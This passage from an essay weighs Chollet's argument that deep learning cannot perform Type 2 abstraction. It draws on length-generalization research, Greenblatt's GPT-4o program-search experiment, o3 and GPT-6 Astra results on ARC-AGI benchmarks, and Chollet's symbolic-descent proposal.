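A stricter test is to train a network on short numbers and then have it add longer ones, since a child who can carry across ten columns can also carry across forty. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer et al., 2026) cites a 2021 experiment in which Nogueira and colleagues trained models on 15-digit sums. None could add 20-digit numbers, not even the largest, which had 3 billion parameters, 60 times as many as the smallest. Training on 30-digit sums generalized to 60 digits, but beyond a certain point extra data made little difference.

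A different training procedure goes much further. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), a transformer first learned from 2 million sums of up to 16 digits, written backward so that the carry moves in the direction of writing. It then answered 50,000 sums that were one digit longer, trained on its own answers, and repeated the process with another digit. It remained almost perfect up to 100 digits without being given any more correct answers. This contradicts the idea that gradient descent cannot extend addition beyond its original data, although people chose the backward format and the gradual increase in length. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) notes that large jumps in length remain hard to achieve reliably, even with careful tuning.

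Yang and colleagues also proved a limit for a learner that perfectly fits every example up to length N. For transformers with two or more layers, no algorithm can use the size of the program the learner is trying to find to calculate how large N must be to guarantee correct answers at every length. If the network calculates with fixed precision, as networks on real computers do, a sufficient N can be calculated, but in the worst case it grows exponentially with the size of the program. In a related result, *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) proves that two fixed-precision transformers that agree on all inputs up to a certain length must agree on all longer ones.

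The impossibility result does not support Chollet's argument, because it applies to program search as well as deep learning. The ideal learner in the proof is a program search that lists every candidate below a given size and discards those that fail on the examples.

### What scale adds

Patel's argument against premise 4 starts from Chollet's point that limited memory forces a model to compress what it learns into reusable programs. Patel expected this pressure to push larger models toward increasingly general programs, and eventually toward general intelligence. Chollet agreed with most of the steps, and added that bigger models learn from fewer examples because they have more reusable parts. He rejected only the last step, because the model is still a curve. Premise 4 therefore depends heavily on premise 3. But Patel's argument also has a gap, because a larger model has more room and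 is under less pressure to compress unless its training data also grow.

Chollet attributes scaling laws to memorization. Knoop and Chollet argue that when a benchmark consists of exam-style questions, a model can memorize the kinds of solution it needs, and that a bigger model with more data memorizes more of them and scores higher. This may well explain rising exam scores, but the best-known scaling laws measure how well a model predicts text. Memorizing patterns and learning general rules would both improve prediction, so smooth improvement with scale is poor evidence for either.

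Length generalization gives premise 4 better support. Yang and colleagues point out that scaling laws fail to predict it and that model size is often not the deciding factor. Chollet later cited GPT-4.5 as similar evidence. According to The Decoder, he stressed that the model was far larger than its predecessors but had barely improved on ARC. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) wrote that large-scale pretraining, the initial training on vast amounts of text, had "plateaued on true generalization."

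People who believe in scaling often cite *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Like the history Knoop told, it describes general methods overtaking human expertise as computing became cheaper. But Sutton named two such methods, search and learning, and his examples include the search that beat Kasparov at chess, so the essay is not a reason to prefer bigger networks to program search. His warning against relying on human expertise does apply to hand-built DSLs such as the one that won the 2020 ARC contest.

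### Guided program search

Chollet's remedy is to keep the program search but guide it with a neural network. Knoop and Chollet compare this to planning a trip on the Paris metro. Two stations either have a direct connection or they don't, and the number of possible routes grows quickly with the number of stops. A map puts the stations on a flat surface, so you can draw a straight line to your destination and consider only the routes that run roughly that way. This gives you a quick Type 1 guess, but you still have to check the connections, which is Type 2, because stations that are close on the map may be on different lines.

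This can make the search much faster. If a DSL has 50 operations and the solution takes 5 steps, a brute-force search has 312.5 million (50⁵) possible programs to test. If a network keeps only the 5 most promising operations at each step, 3,125 (5⁵) remain. A computer that tests 1,000 programs per second could try them all in about three seconds, compared with about three and a half days without the network. But the network may discard an operation the solution needs. If it keeps the right one 90% of the time at each step, it keeps all five only 59% of the time.

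Chollet suggested two ways to use a neural network on ARC. The network could place programs in a continuous space and direct the search to a promising region. Or it could place grids in such a space, draw a line from the input grid to the output grid, and use the grids along that line as rough intermediate steps.

### Greenblatt's experiment

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, tried a crude version of guided search in June 2024 and described it in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*. For each puzzle, GPT-4o wrote about 5,000 Python programs, and ordinary software ran them on the examples. Greenblatt then showed GPT-4o what the 12 most promising programs had got wrong, and it wrote about 3,000 revisions. He submitted the three most common answers from the programs that reproduced every example.

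The method solved 50% of a random sample of 100 public evaluation tasks, whereas GPT-4o scored 9% on that set when asked for the answer directly. Revision alone raised the score from 37% to 50%. The public puzzles might have been in GPT-4o's training data, but a version of the method with 2,048 programs per task scored 43% on the ARC Prize leaderboard.

Without revision, each doubling of the number of programs added about 3 percentage points. Researchers call such returns log-linear, because accuracy rises in a straight line when the number of programs grows exponentially. At this rate, ten more points require about ten times as many programs. Greenblatt estimated that reaching 70% would take about 2 million programs per puzzle even with revision, and Knoop put the number needed to beat ARC at more than 100 million. ARC Prize expects this log-linear pattern wherever a search can check its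 answers against an external verifier.

Greenblatt and Chollet drew opposite conclusions from the result. Greenblatt argued that GPT-4o must be learning something from the examples in its prompt, because several thousand random Python programs would almost never include the right one. Chollet replied that generating many programs and checking each one is program synthesis, with the language model supplying the intuition. Both descriptions fit, because the network narrowed a vast space of possible programs to a few thousand candidates, which is hard to explain as mere retrieval, but it could not reliably identify the right one.

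### Three claims of different strength

Chollet's argument can support any of three claims:

- (a) Larger pretraining alone will not produce general intelligence.
- (b) Networks trained by gradient descent cannot do Type 2 abstraction at all.
- (c) General intelligence requires a separate symbolic search engine.

Chollet clearly holds (a). "You cannot purely scale the current approach and get there," he said in the lecture with Knoop. Many of his opponents agreed. Patel reported that even enthusiasts for scale expected to add reinforcement learning and more computation at test time, which they thought would be fairly straightforward. Chollet, however, thought this was the hard part.

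Chollet is inconsistent on (b). He told students that "you cannot add numbers with a Transformer" and traced the failures to an intrinsic limit of all deep learning. The trained adders and the modular clock refute the literal claim. At other times he was more careful, calling transformers a poor fit for Type 2, granting that language models generalize to some degree, and describing the two types as a spectrum. He has also recalled that early work on theorem proving convinced him that gradient descent does not find discrete algorithms even when a network could represent them. The evidence does not refute a weaker version of (b), that gradient descent finds exact procedures unreliably and needs far more examples than a program search does.

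The 2024 texts also commit Chollet to a form of (c). Knoop and Chollet state that "you have to leverage discrete program search" to reach Type 2, and Chollet told Patel that such a search would form the outer structure of the system. But the only symbolic parts of Greenblatt's system, which Chollet counted as program synthesis, were a Python interpreter and some code for selecting programs. One commenter under Greenblatt's post objected that if an interpreter is enough, the claim that symbolic methods are necessary is not very interesting. Another replied that a language model could still disprove the claim by reading an ARC puzzle and writing down the answer without running any code.

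## How reasoning models tested the argument

### o1 and o3

OpenAI released a preview of its reasoning model o1 in September 2024. The company had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, to improve o1's intermediate steps, or chain of thought. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), o1-preview solved 21.2% of the public evaluation tasks and 18% of the semi-private ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a conventional language model from Anthropic, solved 21% and 14%. It took about 18 seconds per task, while o1-preview took four minutes.

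In his lecture with Chollet a month later, Knoop said that if language models could not beat ARC, o1 could not either. He expected an outsider to solve ARC, rather than a commercial laboratory training massive models. He thought a model with 7 billion parameters and fewer than 10,000 lines of code might be enough.

OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, proved him wrong about the laboratories within two months. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes two runs on the semi-private tasks. With 6 attempts per task, o3 scored 75.7%, at what ARC Prize later estimated was $26 a task. With 1,024 attempts and 172 times the computing power, it scored 87.5% at $4,560 a task. Paying a person to solve a task costs about $5. OpenAI had trained this version on 75% of the public training tasks, and the o3 it released in April 2025 was a different model. Even without o3,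 ARC-AGI-1 was nearing the end of its usefulness, since a large ensemble of contest entries that used little computing power could by then score 81% on the private tasks.

### Chollet's reading of o3

Chollet called o3 a genuine breakthrough and used his own theory to explain it. In his view, an ordinary language model retrieves a stored program and applies it, while o3 builds a new one for each task. The program is the chain of thought, a list of plain-language instructions that the model writes and carries out. For an ARC puzzle it might be "find the largest shape, mirror it, color the copy red." He speculated that o3 explores many chains, backtracks from bad ones, and uses a second model to judge which are promising, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero explores moves in a board game. That would make o3 a form of guided program search, which he had been recommending as a remedy.

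Chollet admitted that his account of o3 was speculation, because OpenAI had not disclosed how the model worked. He also named two ways o3 differed from his own proposal. Ordinary software can run a Python program on the examples to check whether it works, but a plain-language program needs another model to evaluate it, and that model may be wrong about unfamiliar problems. o3 also depended on chains of thought from human experts, while AlphaZero learned by playing against itself.

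Chollet was less cautious when he wrote that o3 proved "architecture is everything" and that more computing power could not have brought GPT-4 to the same score. He may have been right about GPT-4, but the scores do not show that architecture made the difference, because o3 could have been the same kind of network with different training.

### ARC-AGI-2 and refinement loops

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It keeps the grid format of the first version, but the tasks require several steps of reasoning. People need about 300 seconds per task instead of 30. Chollet had expected o3 to score under 30%. The forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* gives the average human score as 60%.

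Most of that year's progress came from what *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) calls refinement loops. A system proposes a solution, tests it on the examples, uses the errors to improve it, and repeats. Greenblatt's revision step in 2024 was a simple case. Poetiq put such a loop around Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which raised its score from 31% to 54% and its cost from $0.81 to $31 per task. A team from the chip company NVIDIA won the 2025 contest, scoring 24% at $0.20 per task by training a small language model further on each puzzle.

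A stranger example is CompressARC, by Liao and Gu. For each puzzle, it starts with a random network of 76,000 parameters and trains it on that puzzle alone to find the most compact description that reproduces the examples. It uses only gradient descent and does not search through alternative programs. It solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle. Brute-force program search achieved roughly the same score in the 2020 contest, though on a different set of tasks.

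By July 2026 GPT-5.6 had reached 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. Chollet and colleagues already suspected that models were learning the test. In one chain of thought, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think called the number 3 green and the number 6 magenta. Those are the correct ARC colors, but the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor any colors. The paper *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a company could go further by having a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. The organizers could not tell whether any company had done this on purpose, or how much it would have helped.

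### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which opened in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid with up to 16 colors and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The score compares the number of actions a system uses with the number people use, so blind trial and error scores badly. People could solve every game, but every frontier model scored below 1%.

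ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 attempts by two models that had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. In one game, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 had worked out by its fourth move that one key rotated a container, and by its sixth that another dipped it in paint, but it never combined the two actions to paint the target. GPT-5.5 mistook a game about combining keys for the arcade game Breakout. Chollet's theory predicts these failures, in which a model relies on resemblance to something familiar instead of a model of the rules.

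An outside program could make up for much of this. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) described Schema, a harness in which a model writes the rules of each game as an executable program, tests the program against what has happened so far, and uses it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.33% to 95.35% with no change to its parameters, though Schema replayed the games that went badly and kept the better result.

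### GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave its results in two harnesses. In the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the visible notes it chose to write. The provider adapter used OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and to condense long conversations. The scores on the semi-private games were:

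| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Sol's score came from the standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that harness. On Hacker News, intenex quoted an ARC Prize estimate that Sol would have scored about 30% with OpenAI's features. Astra was far ahead in either case. Chollet gave Astra's score on the standard harness as 66% in a post, but ARC Prize's published table has 62.7%.

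Astra also needed fewer actions than people did. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and calculated the median number of actions taken by those who finished each level. In the provider adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to continue needing fewer actions than AI systems even after those systems could finish the games.

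Astra's notes attracted as much attention as its scores. In one game it wrote this plan:

```
extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1
```

The 8 and the 10 stand for mechanisms of two colors, and the line lists the changes to make to them, in order. In another game, Astra recorded `Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west`, which gives the player's position, what it is carrying and its direction. Astra invented this shorthand while playing. In a different harness, where it could run code, it wrote separate programs for the maze, the combat and the moving patrols of a single game, and another to check its predictions against what happened.

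By November, GPT-6.2 had scored 98.5%, 95.8% and 100% on the three generations of ARC-AGI. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) notes that the 100% also required the provider adapter. *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen, the kind of outsider Knoop had described, won the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize in December with an open-source system that runs offline. Three other teams also passed the 85% threshold on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks.

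### Symbolic notes from a neural network

Chollet's supporters can say that scores rose only after the laboratories added Type 2 search to language models. The evidence fits his weakest claim, (a), that larger pretraining alone will not produce general intelligence. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that language models without test-time reasoning still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026.

Gary Marcus has campaigned for nearly a decade for AI that builds symbolic models of the world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) found it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that an OpenAI product creates and manipulates such models. He added that nobody knew how robust the ability was, and regretted that OpenAI had revealed so little about how Astra worked.

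The notes are good evidence that symbolic descriptions help with these games, but much weaker evidence for claim (c), that general intelligence requires a separate symbolic search engine. In the standard harness, a neural network apparently wrote the notes, read them back and chose the moves, with no Python interpreter to run them. Two months earlier, Schema had needed an executable program to get similar models past 95%. In the provider adapter, Astra passed 95% without one, although on a different set of games.

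The opposing view is that networks trained by gradient descent learned to do Type 2 abstraction. ACCount37, another commenter in the Hacker News thread, denied that new ideas had been necessary and credited "ten times the params, ten times the test time compute." Jack Cole, whose small model had shown the value of extra training on each puzzle, made a more careful case for deep learning on ARC in a 2025 paper with Mohammad Osman. CompressARC is the clearest evidence for this view because its workings are public and involve no search through programs. CompressARC and Astra together largely refute claim (b), that such networks cannot do Type 2 abstraction at all.

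ACCount37's version has a weakness, however, because OpenAI has not disclosed Astra's size, and the pure scaling view that Chollet attacked in 2024 did not include using more computing at test time. Reinforcement learning on chains of thought was also a new training method as well as a larger-scale use of an old one.

The top row of the Astra table is also hard to square with Chollet's account. With reasoning effort set to none, Astra still scored 96.7% in the provider adapter. If it won by searching through long chains of thought before each move, turning the reasoning off should have lowered the score more. Astra might have planned in its ordinary output instead, and the run cost about $23,500, compared with $18,800 at high effort. Only OpenAI could say what the model was doing with that computing power.

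### Counting every success as search

A more damaging objection is that Chollet's side can relabel any success as program search, so no result could count against the thesis. ARC Prize's treatment of o1 gives some grounds for this. In September 2024, ARC Prize wrote that o1 was "not a departure from the broader paradigm of fitting a curve." In December, in a review of the contest's first six months, it named the o1 preview as a working example of "moving beyond pure deep learning" into program synthesis, although the preview model had not changed. This was more a change of emphasis than a reversal, because the September post had already compared chains of thought to programs.

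The meaning of "program" has also broadened. Chollet and colleagues count a network's parameters as a program when further training adjusts them to a puzzle, so they list CompressARC among the refinement loops. Under that definition, gradient descent is a form of program search, and the 2024 contrast between the two no longer holds.

Still, the thesis has led to testable predictions. Several failed, including Knoop's that o1's approach could not beat ARC and ARC Prize's that people would remain more efficient at the games. Chollet correctly predicted that ARC-AGI-2 would defeat o3, and he also said where o3 differed from his proposal. Claim (c) would be testable if its defenders stated in advance what counts as a separate search engine and a laboratory then opened a successful system for inspection. Without both, people can describe the same chain of thought as learned behavior or as search.

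### Training, cost and prior knowledge

Chollet had pointed out to Patel that a high score is less impressive if the developers prepared for the test. OpenAI had trained o3 on ARC puzzles, though ARC Prize publishes them for that purpose. The essay *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* notes that Chollet also wanted solvers to use little computing power, a condition o3 did not meet at $4,560 a task. Chollet still described o3 as a breakthrough. In a January 2025 post quoted in Willison's *10 posts tagged "francois-chollet"*, he wrote that passing ARC-AGI-1 showed "non-zero fluid intelligence" but said little about how close a system was to human intelligence.

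Targeted training explains ARC-AGI-2 scores better than ARC-AGI-3 scores. In November 2026 Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2's puzzles and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3's games, so practice on the puzzles does not carry over to the games. The hidden games are also designed to differ from the public ones. But Chollet warned in February 2026 that scores would rise fast if labs targeted the games directly, and OpenAI may have trained Astra on thousands of games it made itself.

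Chollet's 2019 formula divides skill by both prior knowledge and experience. ARC-AGI-3 counts only the actions a player takes in the game, so its comparison with people doesn't adjust for earlier practice. Astra learned each game from fewer actions than the median person, but a person who had practiced on thousands of similar games would also have an advantage.

Program search remains cheap for what it can do. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, a program search system with no neural network that solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks at $0.000035 per task. Combined with NVIDIA's 2025 winner, AlexNot scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. The combined result supports Chollet's view that program search and deep learning complement each other, but it does not show that search is indispensable,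 since far more accurate systems exist.

### Proofs of open problems

Mathematics offers a test outside ARC, because Knoop and Chollet class it as Type 2, along with reasoning and planning, and an open problem has no published solution for a model to memorize. When OpenAI launched Astra, it said in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model had already helped solve long-standing open problems. Pixel Magazine reported in *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) that Astra solved two of 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, at up to $300 per attempt. AI systems have since proved harder results.

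Both Erdős proofs passed a check in Lean, a programming language that accepts a proof only if every step follows exactly. A proof that only resembles a correct one fails, so these results count heavily against claim (b). Some of the steps may have come from existing proofs, but combining known steps into a new structure is what Chollet means by Type 2.

Chollet and his colleagues had allowed for such successes in their January 2026 report, which said that reasoning models can automate any field where they have enough background knowledge and an exact way to check answers. Mathematics has both. But this limit differs from the one in the 2024 lecture, which was about the kind of abstraction a network can perform. Claim (c) can't be defended by pointing to Lean either. Lean is a symbolic program, but it was used here to check the proofs, and something else had to find them.

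### Symbolic descent

After Astra, Chollet wrote that progress had been about twice as fast as he anticipated. He had expected a frontier model to saturate ARC-AGI-3 in about a year, and it took six months. Pixel Magazine reports that he moved his AGI forecast to an earlier date. In March he had put it at around 2030, according to Summify's *François Chollet*, a summary of his interview with the startup investor Y Combinator.

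He has not joined the laboratories in building larger networks. His own company, Ndea, is working on what he calls symbolic descent, "an alternative to Deep Learning itself." Instead of adjusting the parameters of a large curve, the method is supposed to find the smallest symbolic model that explains the data. The underlying idea, minimum description length, is to choose the model M that makes

L(M) + L(D | M)

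as small as possible, where L(M) is the length of the model and L(D | M) is the length of whatever else you need to reproduce the data D. For the numbers 3, 6, 9 and so on up to 3,000, "multiples of 3 up to 3,000" is much shorter than the list and leaves nothing over. Gradient descent cannot look for such a model directly, because symbols change in jumps and provide no slope to follow.

Chollet hopes that models of this kind will learn from much less data, cost less to run and generalize better. He suggests that the core of an AGI might be fewer than 10,000 lines of code that work on a large store of knowledge. His case against deep learning has softened. In the interview he accepted that scaling it was producing results but argued that it was far from the most efficient way to get them. He gave his own approach a 10 to 15% chance of success.
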